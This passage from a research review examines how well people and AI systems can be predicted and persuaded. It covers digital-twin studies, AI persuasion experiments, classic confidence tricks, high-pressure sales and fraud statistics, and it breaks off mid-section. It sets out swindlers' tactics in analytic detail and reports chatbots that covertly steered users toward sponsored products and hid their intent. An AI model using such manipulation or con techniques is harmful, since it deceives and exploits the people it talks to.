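Adding hundreds of a person's answers to demographic facts barely improved the accuracy of predictions. The answers did help distinguish people from one another, but the correlation was only 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variance. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

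Ahn and colleagues reanalyzed these data and three other datasets. In all four, predicting that everyone would give the average answer was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This comparison favors the average because it is calculated from other people's answers to the same question, while most of the models had to estimate what people generally say. But a company with many customers often has such answers.

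When Ahn and colleagues removed the averages, the twins explained between 2% and 11% of the variance between people. In the two datasets where they tried ridge regression, a standard statistical method, it explained 9% and 15% using the same personal records, two to three times as much as the twins did. It did better partly because it could learn from other people's answers to each question. So language models don't use all the information in the records, but even ridge regression fell far short of the 61% ceiling. The two models they examined that had been trained on people's answers captured less of what was distinctive about a person's answers to particular questions than the untrained versions did.

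Other recent studies find a similar gap between the measures. In Zhang and Ma (2026), *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, twins were 68 to 72% accurate across 17 tasks, but most correlations on single questions were below 0.30. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave older language models people's social-media posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, which were weakest for people with unusually high or low scores.

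### Relevant data and abundant data

Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results with twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey. The twins reached a correlation of 0.59 across people on 183 questions they hadn't seen. These questions came from the same survey as the twins' information, which covers topics such as work, family and household equipment. Someone's answers about their job are good predictors of their other answers about work, so this was probably an easier task than predicting reactions to a new experiment.

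Ahn and colleagues' results help explain why relevance matters so much. Nearly 90% of the stable differences between people are specific to the question, as when somebody likes jazz but dislikes cilantro, and only a small part comes from some people giving higher answers to everything. A general description of a person's character does little to predict such specific tastes. The twins recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences, while the person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Similarly, Zhang and Ma found that twins given only the personality-related answers predicted personality nearly as well as twins given everything.

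### Centaur

Language models can also predict people's choices in psychology experiments without knowing who the people are. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that Centaur outperformed existing cognitive science models, which researchers usually design by hand for a particular kind of task.

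Centaur could predict people who weren't in its training data and could handle some new tasks, which would be impossible if people's choices had little in common. Kinzinger and Hartmann summarize a follow-up with a larger collection of experiments, in which describing a person to an ordinary chatbot did not improve its predictions of that person's choices. Training a language model to be a chatbot also made it less like people in these experiments, so a more helpful assistant may be a worse model of its users.

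### Limits of data and limits of principle

Some of the failures reflect the data researchers had. The organizers of the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, left out genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy. Less conventional data can help. In *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment*, language models analyzed essays by people born in Britain in 1958 and predicted their cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments.

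Chance events are harder to overcome. Bella's father died within six years of her being 9, and even a perfect model of her at that age would not have included his death. Predicting it would have required a model of him and of whatever killed him. The interviews suggest both that luck plays a major role in people's lives and that social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Sara McLanahan, who helped run the challenge, presented these as alternatives when she spoke to Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs.

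Chaos might limit prediction even without such accidents. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten days. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Greater intelligence can't remove this limit because no measurement is perfectly precise. Heninger and Johnson also report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. They think chaos likely makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

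Nobody knows whether chaos in neurons spreads to the whole brain or affects what people do, as Heninger and Johnson acknowledge. The retest results show that whatever chaos there is leaves much of a person's behavior stable for weeks. Chaos also limits distant forecasts much more than near ones, and a seller or a swindler mostly needs to know how somebody will respond in the next few minutes. The overall statistics of a chaotic system can also remain predictable. For example, a climatologist can't forecast the weather on a given day next July but knows that the month will be warm.

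### Exploiting what people have in common

A better modeler's advantage over people may therefore come mostly from patterns that many people share. Aaronson's program could predict key presses because most people alternate too much, and Leela beats people at odds chess without modeling its particular opponent. The adversary that provoked mistakes in Dezfouli and colleagues' key-pressing task used the same general plan for everyone.

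If a modeler can learn the regularities in a person's behavior from other people's data, people can't protect themselves just by keeping their own data private. Learning about a common mistake may protect them better, if they can then avoid it. Whether tailored messages are more persuasive is a separate question from how well one person can be predicted, since even weak predictions about individuals could be profitable across millions of people.

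The main exception is behavior that repeats. A supermarket with years of a customer's receipts can probably predict next week's shopping well, even if it cannot predict how the customer would vote or respond to a stranger asking for money.

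## Does knowing a person better make persuasion stronger?

In the largest experiments so far, personal information made AI systems only slightly more persuasive. Current systems are still more persuasive than skilled people, apparently because they give their audience more information.

A persuader can use a model of its target in three ways. It can use personal data to choose a message beforehand, as a campaign does when it sends parents an advertisement about schools. It can adapt during a conversation, such as by answering an objection the other person has just raised. Or it can rely on what moves people in general, as a charity does when it tests ten appeals and sends everyone the best one. Only the first requires data about the individual in advance, and the third doesn't require predicting how any individual will respond.

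### Messages written from personal data

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an experiment with 8,587 Americans that used 200-word messages written by GPT-4 on four political issues. Some people read a generic message. Others read one tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, religion and party. A third group read messages tailored to false details.

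| Message | Increase in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Generic** | 6.20 |
| **Tailored to the reader** | 4.83 |
| **Tailored to false details** | 3.12 |

The gap between the generic and the correctly tailored messages could easily be chance. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no significant difference either. But the falsely tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones, so a bad model of the target can be worse than none. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two studies of charity appeals. Falsely personalized messages did worst in both, while correct personalization raised donations in only one. Since individuals are hard to predict, a campaign that has to guess people's characteristics would often guess wrong.

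*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether having personal details about someone makes a debater more persuasive. In live debates of about ten minutes, 900 people each argued an assigned side of an issue against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side afterward, compared with a human opponent without these details.

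| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Person with details** | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| **GPT-4 without details** | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| **GPT-4 with details** | +81% | +26% to +161% |

The 81% combines the effect of the details with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates their effect. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error. The corrected estimate is +49%, with an interval from −3% to +128%, so the details may have helped a lot or not at all.

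### What adds more than personal data

A much larger experiment gives a more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. These are the gains from changing one thing at a time:

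| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| **Using personal information** | 0.4 |
| **Using a model ten times larger** | 1.6 |
| **Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence** | 2.3 |
| **Selecting replies with a trained predictor, open models** | 2.3 |
| **Selecting replies with a trained predictor, companies' own models** | 0.6 |
| **Using a newer version of GPT-4o** | 3.5 |

An average conversation moved people by about 9 points, and personal information made it roughly 5% more effective. The researchers tried three ways of using this information, including telling the model what the person thought about the issue and why, but none added more than a point.

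The trained predictor is itself a model of the person being persuaded. It learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to estimate how far a reply would move someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which is about the effect a version of GPT-4o had. The predictor worked even without personal details because it combined what had moved other people with what this person had just written.

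More persuasive systems generally made more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself, so other features of the conversations may also have mattered.

Gains in persuasion often came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling another model to make things up increased its false claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

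### Adapting to the other person

In the same experiments, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models. This might be because the models adapted to people's replies, but a conversation also has room for more information. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

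*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates understanding a target from persuading it. In its game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target knows only some of the proposals' effects, and it won't choose the one the persuader wants if it learns either nothing more or everything, so the persuader has to reveal the right facts and withhold others. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in the rest it had to ask or guess.

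Moore and colleagues compared people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The table shows how often each succeeded:

| Target | o3, had to find out | o3, could see | People, had to find out | People, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Program that responds only to relevant facts** | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| **People with assigned preferences** | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| **People with their own preferences** | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

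o3 failed to persuade the program when it had to find out what its target knew and wanted. It persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, although it asked very few questions and mostly gave them a lot of information. People also volunteered information about themselves and could be persuaded in ways that didn't work on the program. So o3 could persuade people without first working out much about them.

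The 94% result suggests that the right knowledge could still make persuasion much more effective. A persuader who knows which facts someone is missing and which outcomes they care about has a much more useful model than one who knows their age and party. But the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the improvement from 43% is not statistically significant when Moore and colleagues exclude fewer games.

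### Current models against skilled persuaders

A review of seven earlier studies, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, concluded that language models could match people at persuasion, depending on the setting. Newer models have done better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders, using cash prizes to motivate the people. The table shows how far each group moved people's political attitudes, compared with a chat about something neutral:

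| Persuader | Effect, in points |
|---|---|
| **Randomly chosen laypeople** | 4.7 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 |
| **The best laypeople from a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 |
| **Elite debaters, including four world champions** | 8.3 |
| **The debaters after coaching** | 9.7 |
| **AI** | 13–14 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterward, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

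The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. If its lead had come from understanding its partners better, some of that lead would probably have survived, although shorter messages also leave less room to use that understanding. The AI's advantage therefore looks like greater capability, mainly in producing relevant information quickly, rather than better prediction of its partners.

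### Why the findings on personalization differ

Findings disagree partly because personalized messages are compared with different things. Personalized GPT-4 clearly beat people who had no personal details, but it didn't clearly beat GPT-4 without them. On one of Hackenburg and Margetts's issues, support for NATO, correctly tailored messages beat falsely tailored ones but did worse than generic ones. Comparing only the two kinds of tailored message would have made personalization look effective.

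The kind of data may matter too. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found an advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality. Teeny and Matz argued that psychological data like these are richer than the demographic facts GPT-4 had received. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) answered that demographic facts shape political views and are what campaigns actually have. It also noted that several of the studies with better results hadn't directly measured changes in attitude. People may rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's style affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect donations.

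Personalization added little in either static messages or conversations, though static messages might seem to need personal data more, because people reveal their views in conversation anyway. Message length could matter more than format. In the debates, GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than it does for a system that can present twenty. The larger effect in the debates could also be due to chance, since its interval is wide enough to include a small effect.

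### Actions, repeated contact and time

Most of these results concern attitudes, which may be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions and support the organizations behind them. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

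The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. So knowing whether someone already agrees could help a persuader choose between arguing with them and asking them to act, even if knowing their age and occupation does little to improve the argument.

AI also raised more money than professionals. In the 2026 comparison with skilled persuaders, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They gave 21 pence more on average after talking to the AI than after a neutral chat, and 7 pence more after talking to canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

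The effects on attitudes faded too. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Repeated conversations might preserve these effects or teach people to distrust the persuader. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader advised people during a ten-question quiz, sometimes steering them to the right answer and sometimes to the wrong one. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not.

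Longer experiments have not yet settled whether knowing a person better makes persuasion stronger. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI system about relationships on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had personal information, but the system was giving advice, not trying to change their views. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on 770 Italians who each had four weekly conversations with a persuasive chatbot.

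Four weeks is short compared with a friendship or years with the same doctor. The participants were also mostly talking to strangers, and researchers paid them for their attention. Signing a petition or giving away part of £1 is a small commitment, so the results don't show how much personal knowledge would help somebody trying to change a vote, a medical decision or an investment. Years of contact might give a persuader the kind of specific knowledge that seemed to help o3, but they would also give the other person time to learn what the persuader wants.

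### Good reasons and manipulation

Persuading someone with good reasons means giving them accurate, relevant information that they can judge for themselves. Manipulation bypasses that judgment, for example through false claims, misleading omissions, pressure or a hidden motive. Both can produce the same change on a 100-point scale, and most of the experiments above measure only that change.

Checking the facts helps to tell them apart, but it isn't enough. In Moore and colleagues' game, a persuader can win with true statements by leaving out those that would lead the target to choose differently. People are also poor at noticing false claims. In the comparison with skilled persuaders, the share of claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had lied (0.05), and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

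The quiz comes closer to separating the two, because each question had a right answer. People chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% when a human did. Claude's lead was larger when it was misleading people, but this may be partly because most people were already choosing correctly, which left little room for improvement.

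*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested something closer to manipulation. The researchers secretly made a fifth of an e-book catalog "sponsored", then let 2,012 people choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot. Of the people using the search engine, which gave sponsored books better placement, 22% chose one, compared with 61% of those using a chatbot that promoted them in conversation. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot's promotion was no evidence that a book would suit the reader. Most people didn't notice the steering, and labeling the books as sponsored didn't significantly reduce it. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, fewer than one person in ten detected it.

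## What do confidence tricks and high-pressure sales show?

In a classic confidence trick, or con, the target believes he is the better modeler. *The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940) describes the fight store, a swindle common in the United States in the early 1900s. Maurer, a linguist, learned how it worked by talking to professional swindlers.

A stranger tells the target that he is the secretary of a millionaire who travels with a boxer and bets heavily on him. The millionaire has treated the secretary badly, so he has arranged for the boxer to go down in the tenth round. He can't bet against his employer, so he needs someone to place the bet and share the winnings. The target meets the millionaire, goes home for his money and bets it. But in the sixth round the millionaire's boxer lands a blow over his opponent's heart, and the opponent collapses with blood spurting from his mouth. A doctor pronounces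 him dead. The millionaire takes the stakes, and everyone rushes out of town before the police can arrest them as accessories to manslaughter.

Everyone except the target is an actor, including the man who appears to die. The target thinks he can predict the fight and the millionaire can't, but he is choosing his best response to a millionaire who doesn't exist. The swindlers have correctly predicted that he will bet and then leave without complaining.

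### The stages of a long con

Later swindlers replaced the boxing ring with the "big store", a fake gambling club or broker's office full of accomplices. Maurer lists ten steps in these cons. The other columns give the predictions and beliefs each step relies on.

| Step | What the swindlers predict | What the target believes |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Find and investigate someone well-to-do** | He has money and wants more | Nothing yet |
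| **2. Gain his confidence** | He will trust a friendly stranger | He has met an honest man by chance |
| **3. Introduce him to a second swindler, the insideman** | He will trust his new friend's contact | The insideman is rich or well connected |
| **4. Show him a dishonest way to make money** | A sure thing will overcome his scruples | Somebody else is the victim |
| **5. Let him make a profit** | Winning will overcome his doubts | The scheme works |
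| **6. Find out how much he will invest** | He will reveal what he can raise | He is planning with partners |
| **7. Send him home for the money** | He will come back with it | He is about to get rich |
| **8. Take it in the big store** | He will accept the staging as real | The club or office is genuine |
| **9. Get him out of the way** | Fear or confusion will make him leave | An accident ruined the plan |
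| **10. Prevent legal action** | He won't want to confess, and bribed officials won't pursue the case | Complaining would incriminate him |

The swindlers do learn about the individual. According to Law & Liberty's *Homo Sapiens*, the "roper" who found the targets was a good listener and could judge from casual conversation whether somebody was suitable. But the swindlers don't need to predict in detail what an arbitrary person would do, because they pick a promising target, test him with small steps and control almost everything he sees. The early profit in step 5 works like the generous early repayments by the selfish program in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game.

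Maurer accepts the swindlers' maxim that "you can't cheat an honest man." It fits cons that offer the target a share in a crime, but not fraud in general. The FTC reports that some of the costliest scams now start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuades people to move their savings to "protect" them. The maxim also gives swindlers an excuse. The sociologist Erving Goffman observed that they avoid remorse by telling themselves the victim is a fool who wanted to make money illegally.

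### Calming the victim

Goffman (1952), in *On Cooling the Mark Out*, argues that the victim, or "mark", loses his view of himself as a shrewd man as well as his money. He commits himself to that view by joining in what looked like a sure thing, and then finds that he is an easy target. He may be angry enough to go to the police or chase the swindlers, so one of them sometimes stays behind to "cool" him by helping him see the loss in a way he can accept.

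Goffman finds the same process in firings, failed exams and rejected marriage proposals, and describes several ways of doing it. The cooler can let the victim rage until the anger weakens. He can stall by suggesting that the money may not be lost, which gives the victim time to get used to the loss. Or he can help the victim keep the affair secret, so that the victim has failed only in his own eyes. The cooler has a natural excuse to stay with the victim because he has posed as a friend.

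Goffman's essay offers examples, not data, so it doesn't show how well cooling works. Maurer reports that swindlers and police officials both estimated that roughly 90% of victims never complained, but to complain, many of those victims would have had to confess to an attempted fraud of their own.

A cooler can also prepare the victim for a second loss. Patterson Smith's *The Literature of Fraud and Swindling* describes swindlers who promised to help recover the money if the victim waited in another city, and then another. Some victims invested more to win back their losses. The modern equivalent is the recovery scam, in which a fictitious law firm or official offers to retrieve stolen cryptocurrency. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion.

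### Letting the victims select themselves

Much fraud starts before the fraudster knows anything about the target. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why emails that offer a share of a hidden fortune are so implausible, when a more believable story would attract more replies. In one online collection, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, although many people associate the country with this scam.

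Herley's answer is that extra replies can be expensive. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with each person who replies takes a lot of work, and most people who answer a believable email will become suspicious before they pay. Suppose that each false lead costs the fraudster $20 of work, and each person who pays brings in $2,000 after costs:

| Opening email | Replies | People who pay | Gain from them | Cost of false leads | Profit |
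|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Believable** | 1,000 | 5 | $10,000 | $19,900 | −$9,900 |
| **Implausible** | 100 | 4 | $8,000 | $1,920 | $6,080 |

The implausible email loses one victim but avoids 899 false leads. If a victim brings in G and a false lead costs C, answering every reply is profitable only if the share of repliers who will pay is above C/(G + C), which is about 1% here. The fraudster doesn't have to work out who is gullible, because people who see through the email don't reply.

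Predicting who will pay would be difficult anyway. A fraudster would need many examples of past victims to learn what distinguishes them, and when victims are rare, finding those examples costs more than most fraudsters can afford. Suppose one person in 1,000 pays and each attempt costs $20. A fraudster who starts with $10,000 then has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim.

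Herley's argument is a model that he didn't test against fraudsters' actual earnings. Fraudsters may use the Nigerian story only because they copy each other's emails. But the argument explains how an email that looks stupid to most people could be profitable.

### Predictable reactions

Once somebody responds, a fraudster can rely on reactions that most people share. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) derives seven principles from the BBC series *The Real Hustle*. For the series, Wilson and two other presenters recreated several hundred scams on unsuspecting people, secretly filmed the victims and then returned their money.

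- **Distraction:** People absorbed in one thing overlook others. Job applicants carefully filled in forms for a fake recruitment agency without asking whether it was real.
- **Social compliance:** People obey apparent authority. Wilson, posing as a police officer, told a man to stay in his chair and then drove away. The man sat there for over 20 minutes.
- **Herd:** People feel safer when others take the same risk. In street card games, the other players are usually accomplices.
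- **Dishonesty:** People who have done something wrong hesitate to ask for help. Somebody who buys a gadget that supposedly adds free credit to a travel card can't easily complain that it doesn't work.
- **Deception:** People take things for what they appear to be. A queue formed at a fake cash machine while the crew was still building it.
- **Need and greed:** People are easier to manipulate once a fraudster knows what they want, whether that is a quick profit or money for an operation.
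- **Time:** People reason less when they have to decide quickly.

A television series is a poor guide to how often these tricks succeed. One applicant to the recruitment agency refused to reveal anything a thief could use, and the producer cut her from the program.

Knowing about a trick may not protect a person from somebody who can watch them, model their precautions and adapt. In Las Vegas, Wilson posed as a parking valet and met a driver who wouldn't hand over his car because thieves had cheated him before. Wilson complimented him on the car and suggested parking it right in front, where the driver could keep an eye on it. Once the driver had parked, Wilson asked for the keys, got them and drove off.

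### High-pressure selling

Salespeople use many of the same reactions, often legally. Maurer thought that swindlers' methods differed from those of legitimate business more in degree than in kind.

A false deadline, such as a discount that supposedly ends tonight, stops a customer from comparing prices or thinking about the purchase overnight. Fraudsters benefit from speed too. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, nearly two thirds of scam victims sent money within 24 hours.

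Agreeing to something small makes a larger request harder to refuse. Farnam Street, a blog, retells the trick that gave the confidence game its name. The swindler started talking to a stranger, got the man to say he trusted him, and then asked to hold the man's wallet as proof. To refuse, the stranger would have had to take back what he had just said. A salesperson can do something similar by first getting a customer to agree that a family's safety is worth paying for.

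Con artists isolate their victims from anyone who might object. Stajano and Wilson describe a card game in New York in which two accomplices blocked a suspicious husband at the back of the crowd. By the time he got his wife's attention, she had lost all her money. He could have helped her without understanding the trick any better than she did, because nobody had yet drawn him into the game. Email fraudsters insist on secrecy to keep such people away.

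### Who loses money

In 2025, Americans sent the FTC 3 million fraud reports, reporting losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and over $12 billion in 2024. Impostor scams were the most common type, with over a million reports, but investment scams cost the most, at $7.9 billion. Reported losses have risen by nearly 430% since 2020. The FTC attributes this largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

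The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers internet crime, including some that involves no deception of the victim, such as data breaches. It counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. Where the complainant's age is known, the figures are:

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 20** | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| **20–29** | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
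| **30–39** | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| **40–49** | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| **50–59** | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| **60 and over** | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,300 |

People over 60 made about a quarter of these complaints, roughly their share of the US population, but they lost far more per complaint than younger people did. That may be partly because they have more savings to lose. *Prevalence of Financial Fraud and Scams Among Older Adults in the United States* (Burnes, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier surveys and estimated that about one older adult in 18 falls victim to fraud each year.

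Victims aren't simply unintelligent either. The Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study Final Report* (2006) found that victims of investment fraud scored higher than non-victims on questions about finance. Financial knowledge itself may not be the cause, since people who know about investing are also more likely to have money to invest and to listen to an offer. The survey reported by PYMNTS similarly found that younger, affluent and college-educated people had the highest exposure to scams, though people exposed to a scam don't necessarily lose money.

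All of these figures depend on what victims report. The FTC estimates that the true cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported amount. For people aged 60 and over, its estimates range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. This wide range reflects how little is known about unreported fraud. In 2025 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the government develop an overall estimate and a common definition of scams, but the FBI disagreed.

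Some victims are ashamed, and others never notice that they were cheated. Maurer writes that a big store could take $75,000 from a man and hide the swindle from him. Stajano and Wilson describe thieves who take a few dollars from each of thousands of credit cards. Like the people with the weaker agent in Project Deal, the cardholders may not know they have lost anything.

### What targets can learn

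Targets also have a model of the people trying to persuade them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argue that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics throughout their lives and use this knowledge to decide how to respond. Recognizing a tactic changes its meaning, so that a compliment from a salesperson, for example, becomes evidence of what the salesperson wants. Targets can use what they know about most swindlers without knowing the individual they face, just as swindlers can rely on how most people behave.

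People may not use this knowledge if they think that only others are gullible. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught people to distinguish advertisements that cited real experts from those that used fake ones. The training made the misleading advertisements less persuasive, and it worked best when the researchers also showed participants that such an advertisement had fooled them personally. According to Salon's review of *The Big Con* (1999), swindlers count on targets who think they are too sharp to fall for anything.

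Warnings can help even people who have lost money before. In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues warned past fraud victims about a scam, then had a former telemarketer call them two or four weeks later with a mock scam. Warnings about the same scam and about a different one both made people less likely to accept it. The same-scam warning produced more outright refusals, but its effect faded.

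Fraudsters can also exploit warnings. Stajano received an email, supposedly from a Nigerian anti-fraud force, that offered $4.5 million in compensation to each victim of Nigerian email scams.

A cooling-off rule protects buyers without requiring them to recognize a trick. Under Britain's Consumer Credit Act of 1974, people who sign certain agreements at home have several days to cancel. In the US, an FTC rule allows three business days for many door-to-door sales. During that time, buyers can think without the salesperson present and ask someone else for advice, which weakens the effect of both the salesperson's deadline and the buyer's isolation.

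But the buyer still has to cancel, and in Sovern's *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), sellers reported that customers rarely do. Many may be satisfied, while others may not know about the right or may not want to admit a mistake. The right is also useless against a fraudster who has vanished with the money. A delay before the payment goes through would be more useful in that case.

### When conversation becomes cheap

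AI could change which scams are profitable. The FBI's 2025 figures are the first to count AI-enabled scams separately. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Scammers used AI to create fake social profiles, cloned voices and identity documents. These make a disguise more convincing, but they don't require predicting the victim better.

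The FBI acknowledges that the true numbers may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them.

A program that can hold the whole conversation would undermine the reason for sending implausible emails. Suppose it cuts the cost of a false lead in the earlier example from $20 to 20 cents. The believable email would then earn more than the implausible one, $9,801 compared with $7,981. Answering every reply would be profitable even if only one person in 10,000 who replied ended up paying. Fraudsters could then afford to pursue people who would have ignored the old emails, and could collect enough examples of victims to learn who is likely to pay.

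Automating the conversation would also weaken a defense that Herley recommends, wasting fraudsters' time with fake victims. In one of his examples, making real victims ten times rarer among the targets reduces the number a fraudster can profitably find by a factor of about 1,000. The defense works because each false lead takes a lot of the fraudster's effort. The FBI's figures don't measure how common automated conversation has become, because they count complaints that mention AI, whether or not a program held the conversation.

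## How accurately do people predict the AI systems they work with?

To decide what to leave to an AI system, people have to predict what it will do. A programmer wants to know whether it will fix a bug, a doctor wants to know what it would answer about a slightly different patient, and an investor wants to know how it would act with their money. In most experiments so far, people have done poorly at all three kinds of prediction, partly because they expect AI to be more like people than it is.

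### Generalizing from one answer to another

A more capable AI system can do worse than a less capable one on the tasks people choose to give it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) explains this with an example of two systems. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who gives the first system only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. But a user who sees the second solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided, it gets a third of them wrong.

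The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for how people form expectations about an AI system's other answers from the answers they have seen. To measure it, they collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an AI system would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the other answer didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where it was likely to.

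A small language model trained on these judgments predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People tend to assume that a system that fails an easy question will also fail a hard one, which is reasonable for a human student but unreliable for AI. Llama 2, for instance, correctly answered a question about saving and spending but got basic arithmetic wrong.

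Vafa and colleagues then used the trained model as a stand-in for people and tested eight AI systems. GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best of the eight if users relied on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong, and worst if they had to be 99% sure. But the scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. At that level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. The model predicted that people would, on average, give each system's wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right.

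Seeing more of a system's work may not correct this. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) concludes that people also overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. Its 600 participants predicted the time and effort a task would take with and without AI help.

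### Telling right answers from wrong ones

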